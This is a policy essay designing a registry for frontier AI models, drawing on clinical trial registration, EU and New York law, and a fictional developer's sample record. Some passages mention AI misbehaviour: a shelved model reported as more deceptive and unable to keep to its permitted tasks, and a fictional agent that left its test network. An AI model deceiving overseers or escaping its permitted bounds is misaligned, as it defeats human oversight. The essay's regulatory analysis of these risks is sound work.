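Many researchers have missed both the law's 21-day deadline and the journals' stricter one. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked the registration of 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. They found no registration for 89 (28%) and registration only after the trial ended for another 48 (15%). Fewer than half (147) had an entry made before the trial ended that named a clear primary outcome.

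*Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2020) examined a much larger sample of 10,500 papers. About 71% of them gave a registration number. Of the 7,218 trials whose timing the team assessed, only 41.7% were registered prospectively. The two studies don't show a trend, because the earlier one accepted any registration made before the trial ended and the later one was stricter. Some of the late registrations in the second study may have been only days late, and so within the American legal limit. Still, most researchers who registered missed the date that the journals had been asking for since 2005.

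Suppose a trial measures pain, sleep and mobility, and only sleep improves. A sponsor who registers after seeing the data can name sleep as the primary outcome. The paper will then match the registry, and a reader who compares them will be falsely reassured. Late registration also makes the count of trials incomplete. If researchers register only when a journal asks for a registration number, trials that nobody tries to publish never get an entry.

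A late entry still has some value because it records that the trial took place and who ran it. A registry should accept late entries and label them as late. Rejecting them would give developers that miss the deadline a reason not to register at all.

The AI equivalent of enrolling the first patient is running the first test. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can test any of them. A plan filed the day before release would look prospective if compared only with the release date, but the developer could already have months of scores.

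### Developer, family or version

New York registers developers, which is easy because there are few of them and their details rarely change. But test results apply to a particular model, and it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. McKernon and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. It was eight models when OpenAI published it, with sizes spanning three orders of magnitude, and by 2024 at least fifty models could be called GPT-3. A full entry for each would overwhelm the registry's staff.

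"Designing a Frontier AI Model Registry" proposes registering model families. The FDA similarly lets one entry cover several strengths of the same drug but requires a new entry if the drug enters the body in a different way. A developer would file a full entry for the most capable version in each family and list only the names of the others. It would file another full entry when a new version exceeded the family's most capable version by about 20% in size, training compute or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of a dangerous ability. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, every model would have to meet the obligations of the most capable model in its family.

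The requirement to name every version is the best part of this, because the official in the hospital case can do little without it. The 20% rule is weaker, because a rule based on size or data could miss gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Developers now get much of their improvement from this stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of overall ability.

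A developer's decision to repeat its safety tests might be a better trigger for a new registry entry. If a developer thinks a new version has changed enough to need retesting, the registry should have a dated entry for it. This could penalise developers for testing often, so the extra entry would have to be short.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

The company that changes a model often isn't the one that built it. In fine-tuning, a company trains a finished model further, usually for a narrower purpose. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide to the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risks. As a guideline, the European Commission counts a modification as significant if it used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

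New York's definitions count compute differently for models and developers. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) classifies a model as a frontier model based on the total compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes a very large model is therefore probably exempt. That seems right if the firm teaches the model to draft insurance letters, but wrong if it trains away the model's refusal to help with weapons, which may take very little compute.

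Distillation is even harder to handle. By training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, a developer can give it some of the stronger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The first version of New York's law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million. The New York State Senate's amending act, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that text, and the new definitions don't mention distillation. A distilled model is now covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, but developers use distillation to avoid training on that scale.

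The old approach was better for a registry, though a dollar figure goes out of date quickly. When developers release a model they distilled from a registered one, they could instead report its name and the parent's. That takes a minute, and officials would know where else to look when they find a fault in the parent.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public release. They chose this point because early in development nobody knows what a model will be able to do or how much fine-tuning it will need, and developers abandon many models along the way. Release also exposes a model to many people who will try things its developers never thought of. But they admit that a model can do harm before release, if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing, and that governments should eventually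 examine models during development, as they do with drugs and nuclear plants.

The EU's two-week notification deadline can already fall before training finishes, and the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before a large run begins, according to Steptoe. An early registry entry is therefore feasible if it is limited to what the developer knows at that stage, such as a working name, the planned compute and a start date.

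A middle stage could build on New York's law. The New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define extensive use, so a registry would have to. Extensive use could perhaps begin when staff outside the team that built the model can use it, or when the model can act on the company's systems without a person approving each step. An auditor could check the date of either event.

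The three moments suit different parts of the entry. The developer can open the record when training begins, file the test plan before the first planned test and before extensive internal use, and complete the record at release. This takes more work than a single filing, but a filing made only at the start would contain guesses, and one made only at release, like a trial registered after it ends, could include a test plan written to fit the results.

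### Models that never come out

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

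The public knows about this because the press reported it. Neither California nor New York requires a transparency report for a shelved model, and in New York even lending it to an outside tester doesn't count as a release. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires confidential summaries of internal-use risks, which could cover some of these models from 2027. But a company that stopped using a model after poor results might have no risk assessment to summarise, and deception in a test does not always meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

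Clinical trial law requires results even from abandoned trials and trials of unapproved drugs. The case for a similar rule in AI is strong. If developers report only on models that passed, outsiders will overestimate how reliably current methods produce well-behaved models. A company can also keep using a failed model internally, as a research tool or as a source of training data for the next one.

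However, OpenAI did what a safety-minded regulator would want, and if shelving a model means a long form and bad press, the next company may decide that its own results are good enough to proceed. The entry for a shelved model should briefly state that the developer has stopped and why, whether it still uses the model internally, and the results of any planned tests it had already run. The developer should not have to finish the remaining tests on a model it no longer uses.

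### Ten to the 25th or ten to the 26th

A registry needs a way to pick out the models that matter. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while New York and California set theirs ten times higher, which makes a large difference in practice.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that these included some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, which New York also counts, according to a clarification that the forum user backslashN passed on the next day in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

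Most of the year's Claude models therefore don't meet the New York and California definition of a frontier model, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because a company qualifies if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's wording allows for the largest Claude models to be above it. But the transparency report requirement applies to each frontier model, so a company can be on New York's register even if most of the models it sells need no report.

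Kaplan's statement also weakens the best-known argument against the lower figure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 because it was about 100 times below the 10^27 operations of leading models and would burden smaller developers. If some leading models need less than 10^26, the gap for those models is less than tenfold. Sacks may still be right about the burden, but that is a reason to exempt small companies more than to exempt capable models.

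Even a threshold of 10^25 operations will become outdated. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, so developers will get more from the same compute each year. Nesov guessed that the improvements available in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. At that rate, developers could use 10^26 operations to match a model that previously needed 3×10^26, and a fixed legal threshold would cover the older model but miss the newer one.

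Counting operations has its own problems. An 8-bit operation is less precise and takes less computing power than a 16-bit one, but New York's definition counts every "integer or floating-point" operation as one. The preamble to the EU's Act includes computing used to generate artificial training data, whereas New York's definition doesn't mention it. Outsiders also cannot easily check a developer's total. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them would have accused Anthropic of failing to file reports it didn't owe.

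The solution is to require covered developers to declare the compute of every general-purpose model they release, including models below the threshold. Officials would then have a signed figure to check, rather than having to describe models as "highly likely" to be covered.

### Capability, revenue and spending

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues regarded measuring ability directly, rather than using compute as a proxy, as the ideal, but they thought the tests were not good enough. Two years of progress have not settled the matter. In the full title of a November 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

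Even with better tests, a developer would have to test a model to learn whether it passes a capability threshold, and by then it would be too late to register the test plan in advance. Planned compute is a worse measure of danger, but it is a better trigger for the first entry because it is known before training starts. Capability works well as a second trigger, for a model that turns out to be stronger than its compute suggested. The EU has a version of this, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10^25 floating-point operations. New York's definition includes no such power.

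Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed it to help companies pace their own development, not to decide who registers. Kaplan welcomed the data but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 looked better than its reasoning model o3 on loss, but on Anthropic's index of ability o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. Companies also calculate loss on different text, so a common legal limit would first need a common test set.

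McKernon and colleagues would include more models. A model would qualify if it reached any one of three thresholds, which are 10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens (fragments of text) of training data, or 10^12 parameters active at once. The threshold would fall to 10^23 operations if the developer had trained the model mainly on material from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model had proved able to help in one. This lower threshold matters most, because a specialised model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the usual number of operations. But it would also cover university laboratories that work on proteins, which could multiply the number of registrants and end the advantage of a small register.

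A company's finances are easier to measure than a model's ability, and auditors already check them. But New York's revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell, which could raise $3 billion and train one of the strongest models in the world without having to register. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) deals with this by covering a company that trains models above 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but its proposal would be stricter than New York's law for most of its own models. The proposal also largely answers Sacks's objection, since few small developers spend a billion dollars on research.

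The most workable of the available options combines a revenue or spending test to identify the companies, a low compute threshold to identify their models, and a designation power for exceptions. The compute threshold should be set in a regulation that officials review every year, because legislators are slow to revise a number once it is in a statute.

### One model followed through the rules

Larkmoor, a fictional developer, has revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and no earlier model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sells to customers in New York and the EU. On 11 January 2027, it decides to train a model called Heron with 8×10^25 operations.

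The planned run is eight times the EU threshold, so Larkmoor must notify the Commission by 25 January, before training starts on 1 February. It may argue that Heron poses no systemic risk, but it must comply with the rules in the meantime. It has no obligations in New York, because 8×10^25 is below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier developer, and its $2 billion matters only if it is one. If Larkmoor has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, it sends the AI Office a report on Heron's risks when it releases the model on 1 June. New Yorkers can use Heron the same day without any filing in their state.

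In September, Larkmoor decides to improve Heron with another 3×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1×10^26. The model will cross New York's threshold two-thirds of the way through the new run, but the duty applies sooner because the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute. It is safest for Larkmoor to file the disclosure statement and publish a safety framework before the new run starts on 15 September. The transparency report is due when Larkmoor releases the improved version, Heron 1.1, on 1 December. Larkmoor probably doesn't need to notify the EU again, though a company that follows the code must keep its risk report up to date.

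| Date in 2027 | EU | New York | A full model registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–25 January: plans 8×10^25 operations | Notification | Nothing | Opens a record with the planned compute |
| Before the first planned test | Nothing further | Nothing | Test plan |
| 1 June: releases Heron | Risk report, if it signed the code | Nothing | Results and version name |
| Before 15 September: plans 3×10^25 more | Probably nothing new | Disclosure statement and safety framework | New version, with its own test plan |
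| 1 December: releases Heron 1.1 | Updated risk report, if it signed the code | Transparency report | Results for the new version |

If Larkmoor had intended both runs from the start, its New York duties would have begun before 1 February, more than seven months earlier, even though the model and the compute would have been the same. The only difference is the company's internal plan, which DIGIT has no routine way of seeing. A registry entry stating the planned compute would create a dated record of that plan.

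Now suppose Larkmoor lets anyone download Heron, and a second company does the extra training. That company uses 3×10^25 operations, which is more than a third of Heron's original 8×10^25, so in the EU it becomes responsible for the new model and must notify the Commission. In New York, the improved model counts as a frontier model because its total training compute is 1.1×10^26 operations, above the 10^26 threshold. But neither company passed 10^26 on its own, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to file anything there.

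## Choosing the fields of a registry record

Once Larkmoor has to register Heron, what officials can learn about the model depends on the fields on the form. WHO maintains medicine's minimum list of fields, the Trial Registration Data Set. A trial counts as fully registered only if its record covers every item. The current version, 1.3.1, has 24 items, which the table groups by how a reader can use them.

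| What a reader can do | WHO items | Closest match for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the trial | Registry and trial number; date of registration; other identifying numbers; public title; scientific title | Registry number, version names, code name |
| Find who is responsible | Funders; primary sponsor; secondary sponsors; contact for the public; contact for scientists; ethics review | Developer, accountable officer, emergency contact |
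| Know the plan | Countries; health condition; treatments; who may take part; study type; sample size; primary outcomes; key secondary outcomes | Planned compute, evaluation plan |
| Follow its status | Date of first enrolment; recruitment status; completion date | Dates of training, internal use, release and withdrawal |
| Find the results | Summary results; statement on sharing participants' data | Test results, system card |

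Several of WHO's definitions are worth copying. WHO asks sponsors to give a drug's generic name where possible, not its brand name, and to use a company code only until a generic name exists. AI developers also use code names before release, and other companies sell the finished model under different names, so a record needs all of these names.

A trial can also have several identifiers. SPIRIT, a set of guidelines for writing trial protocols, gives the example of a trial by the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine with an NCT number and four other identifiers, including one from a British registry and one from a German registry. Because the record lists them all, software can tell that the three registry entries describe the same trial. Heron's record could link to Larkmoor's EU notification in the same way.

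WHO's original list of 20 items, from 2006, had no place for results. WHO announced four new items in *The Trial Registration Data Set (TRDS) has been expanded* (2017): ethics review, completion date, summary results and data sharing. Registries were working to adopt them by the end of 2019. An AI registry should include a results field from the start, even if the law doesn't yet require anyone to fill it.

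### Boxes and prose

WHO's example of a primary outcome is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score, 18 weeks after treatment ends. If the outcome, method and time point each have their own field, a researcher can search for every trial that uses the Beck score and compare the ones that measure it at 18 weeks, and software can flag any record whose time point later changes. If sponsors put the same facts in a paragraph or an attached document, someone has to read the text of each record to find them.

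Suppose Larkmoor writes that Heron 1.1 "performed acceptably in cyber testing". On a form with separate fields, Larkmoor would instead enter the test (network intrusion), the measure (how many of 40 simulated company networks the model takes over), the conditions (tools on, safeguards off), the limit it set in advance (10) and the result (11). Larkmoor might believe its original sentence, but readers would not learn from it that the model had exceeded the limit.

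Structured fields are still useful, although they are less necessary now that language models can quickly extract facts from thousands of documents. Software cannot extract a number that the developer left out, and such an omission is easy to overlook in free text, whereas a form can reject a blank field. If a case reaches court, an official will also want a figure that the developer entered rather than one inferred by software.

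Boxes with fixed options describe unusual cases badly. The first version of the data set let sponsors answer in free text, because WHO had not yet settled details such as the lists of options. A new AI registry may also have to start with free text for some fields. Even a mature registry should put an optional note beside each box. It should also accept documents as supporting evidence, but no required fact should appear only in a document.

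### Blank, misplaced, vague and late entries

Early trial records had many gaps. *Compliance of clinical trial registries* (2009) sampled 610 records from 21 registries and found that only 29.7% had complete entries for the key clinical and methodological fields. Only 54.1% had complete contact details. The registries were partly responsible. Eleven of the 21 gave sponsors guidelines, which covered a median of 14 of WHO's 20 items.

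The registration form also seems to affect how complete newer records are. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* (2023), a study of COVID-19 trials, found that 97.1% of the ClinicalTrials.gov records lacked information on ethics review. In the Chinese registry, ChiCTR, 61% of records gave too little information about the treatments. When nearly all records lack the same information, the cause is more likely to be how the registry collects or displays it than carelessness.

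Sponsors often enter information in the wrong field. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (2011) examined 152 trials and counted 224 empty fields at first registration. For 45% of these, the information was elsewhere in the record, usually in a free-text description. The primary outcome field was empty in 38.8% of the trials, but only about 7% had no primary outcome anywhere in the record. A search of the outcome field would have missed the outcomes that sponsors had entered elsewhere.

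A registry field can be filled in and still be too vague to be useful. *Registered therapeutic trials in adults with functional dyspepsia* (2026) covers 421 trials of treatments for a type of chronic indigestion, and 99% of them specified a primary outcome. But of the 374 trials whose primary outcome was patients' symptoms, 208 (56%) did not name the questionnaire or scale used to measure them. A sponsor that leaves out the scale can try several and report the one with the most favorable result. PROSPERO, a register of reviews that pool earlier studies, has the same problem. *Registration of systematic reviews in PROSPERO* (2018) covers 150 records. All of them named the general subject of the primary outcome, but only nine gave all five details needed to define it fully.

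Registry staff therefore need a standard for what counts as an answer, such as the one used in *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* (2014). That study classed each outcome as a specific measure, a general domain, vague, an unexplained abbreviation or safety monitoring. An entry passed only if it named a specific measure and, where relevant, a meaningful time frame. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026) similarly describes "pain" or "safety" alone as an inappropriate outcome title. In an AI registry, staff should send back an entry that names only a domain, such as "cyber capability", and ask for a specific measure, such as "networks taken over, out of 40".

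Some entries are specific but added late. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) followed 67 records. At first registration, 22 had no completion date and 10 had no primary outcome, but by the last update every record had both. A completeness check at that point would have missed the earlier gaps, even though researchers who add a primary outcome late may have chosen it after seeing the data.

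Some fields can be filled in late with little harm. Among 122 COVID-19 drug trials in *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025), 78% had no secondary identifying number at first, but fewer than 1% still lacked one at the last registration. This delay does little harm because an identifying number can't be chosen to make a drug look better. Since the harm from late entry depends on the field, each field in an AI registry needs its own due date, and staff should check the field on that date.

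### Testing the 2024 list field by field

McKernon and colleagues proposed eleven kinds of information for an AI registry. They wanted to leave out anything not clearly linked to the registry's goals. A stricter rule would be to ask which official decision each field would change.

| Field | What the developer would report | Decision it could change | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names, version names, release date, market status, contacts | Whom to call, which version to withdraw | Yes |
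| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the weights, training data or code | Whether to attempt a recall | Yes |
| Size | Total and active parameters, the total to within 10% | None that compute does not already settle | No |
| Compute | Operations in all stages of training, to within 10% | Whether the law applies | Yes |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5%; types, from a list | Whether a specialised model needs attention | Types only |
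| Architecture | General design, layers, external memory, inputs and outputs | None | No |
| Hardware | Computing capacity; own premises or cloud; cloud provider | Whom to ask to shut a model down | Provider only |
| Security | How the developer protects weights, data and code | Whether to press for better protection | As a level on a fixed scale |
| Evaluations | Types, methods and results of the developer's tests | Whether to investigate or seek safeguards | Yes |
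| Functions | A few sentences on main and other uses | None | No |
| Monitoring | How the developer watches the model after release | Whether to demand logs before they expire | Log retention only |

Openness, meaning whether people can download a model's weights, is the easiest field to justify. A developer can cut off access to a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. An official who learns of a dangerous fault in a downloadable model should therefore warn possible victims immediately instead of attempting a recall.

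Architecture does not qualify as a field, although the proposal makes a reasonable case for it. A new design can sharply increase a model's abilities, and knowing the design helps an expert interpret the compute figure. But an official would see the same increase more directly in the test results. McKernon and colleagues also concede that regulators would find descriptions of architecture hard to verify and that developers guard these details closely.

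Model size was a more natural field in 2024 than it is now. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Requiring these figures would start a dispute with developers over information that officials rarely need. Researchers who study whether the compute threshold still works would want the figures, but a confidential survey every few years would probably be enough.

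Publishing the locations of data centres could attract spies and saboteurs, and the proposal already leaves them out. Total computing capacity has one good use, as a check on declared compute. If Heron's first training run took 90 days, Larkmoor's machines must have averaged about 10^19 operations a second, so a cluster with much less capacity could not have done the run. But an auditor can ask for the capacity figure when needed.

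McKernon and colleagues suggest adopting a standard framework for reporting security measures, such as the security levels that the research institute RAND defined for model weights. A level is shorter and easier to compare than a written description, and it reveals less that would help a thief.

The functions field is uninformative because most developers could give the same answer. The proposal's example, "This model generates strings of text based on prompts", describes almost every frontier model. Officials would learn more from a link to the model's documentation.

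The registry should require the names of companies that offer the model to others, though not of every customer. An official who has to warn other hospitals about a faulty model needs to know which companies sell products built on it. McKernon and colleagues give this information lower priority, putting a model's major clients on a secondary list of less vital or less practical facts, along with insurance and number of employees.

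### What the list lacks in 2026

The largest gap in the 2024 proposal is the evaluation plan. Developers would report details only of the tests they ran, including successful attempts to get around safeguards.

It also has no field for internal use, because it requires registration only before public release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts internal use as deployment. A registry could include fields for when extensive internal use began and what the model may do without a person's approval. Officials could then request a risk assessment before the model is released.

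A registry record should list the safeguards for each version of a model, and each test result should show which of them were on. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the July 2026 test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a score from that test would not apply to a product with them on. Recording safeguards by version would help an official decide whether to restrict a whole model or only one poorly protected version.

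McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to an incident database so that officials can match each incident to a model, but they don't include incidents in the registry entry. To record an incident, an entry needs only a date, a short description and a link to the full report. An official who sees three similar incidents in two developers' models would know to look for a common cause.

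The record should also name any outside testers, when they tested the model, and their level of access. Testers learn much less from a week with the public product than from a month with the safeguards off. An official deciding whether to commission another test needs to know how much time and access the developer allowed.

The last addition is how much of a company's research is done by AI. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework that would make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models. The group's August blueprint for such a duty would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change.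 ARI adapted this timetable from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The main figure would be the share of computing devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Companies would also report how often people review the output. The companies' own estimates, such as how many researcher hours AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

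ARI gives three reasons for the duty. First, automated research could speed up every other danger and outpace the government's reviews. Second, human oversight weakens as automation grows, so the rules should come early. Third, companies now hold the evidence on whether AI can drive runaway improvement in AI, and they have reasons to keep it private.

"Autonomous" is hard to define. A company could lower its figure by having employees approve work that they have no time to read. ARI partly deals with this by asking whether supervisors can intervene before others use the output, and whether they can still assess it properly given its volume and speed. The share of outputs that a person examined is easier to audit, because answering ARI's questions requires judgement.

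*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, suggests other measures, including capital's share of research spending and how researchers divide their time. Accountants could check capital's share, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, even with no change in how much of the research AI does.

This disclosure passes the decision test, though less clearly than the others. A sharp rise could lead officials to inspect a company or review their thresholds sooner, but it is not yet clear what level should worry them. Because the figure describes a company over three months rather than a single model, it belongs in a company file that each of the company's model records links to.

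### How long the record should be

McKernon and colleagues want a minimal record because they share the critics' worries about paperwork and leaks. Paperwork is a weak reason for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If a full record took one employee two weeks and a developer registered ten versions a year, the work would take 20 weeks, less than half of one person's year. The risk of leaks is a better reason to keep the record short, especially by leaving out architecture and detailed descriptions of security.

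Trial records also suggest that cutting easy questions would do little to make records more complete. In the transfusion study, every record had a sponsor, a public title and a health condition at first registration. Completion dates and outcomes were most often missing, and both require researchers to commit to something. An evaluation plan requires the same kind of commitment from AI developers.

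Updates could become a bigger burden than the first entry. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly updates in favor of a check twice a year, because they expected quarterly updates to bring constant paperwork and little extra safety information. By contrast, ARI wants quarterly reports on research automation. Anthropic proposed in 2025 that companies publish a system card when they deploy a new model or give an existing one a substantial new capability.

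These schedules can coexist if each applies to different facts. The figures on AI research cover a period, so they suit quarterly reporting. Most facts about a model change because of an event, and that event should trigger the update. If Larkmoor removes a safeguard in July, officials should not have to wait until December to find out. A check twice a year would catch updates the developer forgot.

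### A sample record for Heron

The record below is Heron's entry as of 2 December 2027, the day after Larkmoor releases Heron 1.1. The other companies in the record are also fictional. The first version's evaluation plan is in the change history, and the second-to-last and fourth-to-last rows link to fuller documents. The due dates combine the proposals above with the filing stages for training, testing, internal use and release.

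| Field | Entry | Due | Event that forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry number | FM-0014; version 1 is Heron, version 2 is Heron 1.1 | Registry issues it when the record opens, 18 January 2027 | Larkmoor plans a new version |
| Filings elsewhere | EU notification, 22 January 2027; New York disclosure statement, 8 September 2027 | Seven days after each filing | Larkmoor files or amends a document |
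| Names in use | Code name Grey; Heron 1.1; Quill Assistant | Code name before training; others at release | A seller adds or changes a name |
| Related models | Parent: Heron. Derived from Heron 1.1: none | Release, 1 December 2027 | Larkmoor releases a fine-tuned or distilled model |
| Developer | Larkmoor Inc.; accountable officer: chief safety officer | Before training, 1 February 2027 | Owner or officer changes |
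| Emergency contact | Larkmoor duty desk, open day and night | Before training, 1 February 2027 | Contact details change |
| Companies offering it | Larkmoor; Quillmark | Release, 1 December 2027 | A company starts or stops offering it |
| Cloud provider | Tarn Cloud | Before training, 1 February 2027 | Provider changes |
| Training compute | Heron: 8×10^25; Heron 1.1: 1.1×10^26 in total | Planned figures before each run, 1 February and 15 September 2027; final figures at each release | Estimate changes by more than 10% |
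| Types of training data | Text, code and images; no specialised biological or chemical data | Before each run | Larkmoor adds a type |
| Openness | No public access to weights, training data or code | Release, 1 December 2027 | Larkmoor decides to publish any of them; update before publication |
| Evaluation plan | Nine tests. Test 4: network intrusion, 40 simulated networks, tools on, safeguards off. Above 10, Larkmoor limits hacking help to vetted customers | Before the first test of Heron 1.1, 20 September 2027 | Any change, with the reason |
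| Internal use | Extensive since 25 October 2027; may edit company code without approval of each step | Before extensive use, 25 October 2027 | The model gets new permissions |
| Market status | Heron and Heron 1.1 both on sale | Each release | Larkmoor pauses, restricts or withdraws a version |
| Safeguards by version | Heron: misuse filter. Heron 1.1: misuse filter, customer vetting | Each release | Larkmoor adds, weakens or removes a safeguard |
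| Security of weights | RAND level 3, by Larkmoor's own assessment | Before training, 1 February 2027 | Level changes or someone steals the weights |
| Log retention | 180 days | Release, 1 December 2027 | Period changes |
| Test results | Eight of nine filed. Test 4: 11 of 40 networks, up from 6 for Heron; vetting began 1 December. Test 7: no result, because the supplier withdrew the test | Release, 1 December 2027 | Larkmoor repeats a test or corrects a result |
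| Outside testers | Fenwick Lab, 3–21 November 2027, safeguards off | Release, 1 December 2027 | Another outside test ends |
| System card | Dated copy, 1 December 2027 | Release, 1 December 2027 | Any edit |
| Incidents | 2 November 2027: an agent left its test network but reached no outside system | 72 hours after discovery | Investigators learn new facts |
| AI-run research, in the company file | July–September 2027: 12% of research compute; staff reviewed 30% of outputs | 31 October 2027, then quarterly | Material change, within four business days |
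| Last full check | 1 December 2027 | Every six months | Larkmoor finds an error |

An official reading this record would want to ask about test 7, since Larkmoor could have looked for a replacement before release. The dated compute figures would also be useful evidence if an internal document later showed that Larkmoor had planned both training runs from the start.

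## Preventing changes to the tests after the results are known

The limit of 10 networks in Heron's evaluation plan is of little use if Larkmoor can quietly raise it to 12 after the model scores 11. Medical researchers have made similar changes for decades, a practice called outcome switching. They report different outcomes from those they named in advance, or change which outcomes are primary and which are secondary, without saying so. This can make a useless treatment look effective.

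### How a useless drug passes its trial

Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. It names pain as the primary outcome and also measures 19 others, such as sleep, mobility and days off work. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk that a useless treatment will appear to work by chance on any one outcome. If the 20 outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

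Suppose the lucky outcome is sleep. The company writes a paper about a drug that improves sleep, and moves pain to a table of minor results or leaves it out. Readers think they are seeing one test with a 5% risk of error, but the company's method had a 64% risk. If the company had to judge the drug by pain, as it originally planned, the risk would still be 5%.

Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, since people in less pain sleep better, and this lowers the chance of a false success. But trials often measure more than 20 outcomes. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) found a median of 27 per trial. With 27 independent outcomes, the chance of a false success would be 75%.

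### What researchers changed and how editors replied

Chan and colleagues took the protocols of 102 trials approved in 1994 and 1995, including any amendments, from the files of two Danish ethics committees and compared them with the published articles. In 51 (62%) of the 82 trials that defined a primary outcome, the researchers running them had dropped or demoted a primary outcome, promoted a lesser outcome to primary, or introduced a new primary outcome. None of the articles on these trials mentioned an amendment. Chan's team also asked the trial researchers about unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they had none, though the documents for all 42 trials showed otherwise.

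The changes favored statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or unclear in the rest, so they did not always make the treatment look better. Chan and colleagues accept that some researchers may have had a good reason, such as a measurement that proved impossible to take. The evidence of bias was clearer in what the articles left out. The odds that an article fully reported a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. Fully reporting 71% of significant results and 50% of the others would give that ratio.

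Registration later let outsiders compare a trial's published paper with its public plan. In a 2009 study, Mathieu and colleagues made this comparison for the 147 trials in their sample that were adequately registered. In 46 of them (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The team could judge whether the change favored a statistically significant result in 23 of those 46 trials, and it did in 19.

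A team at Oxford then tried to get such papers corrected. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lets researchers change outcomes if they declare and explain the change in the paper. The team counted declared changes as correct, and still found that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction.

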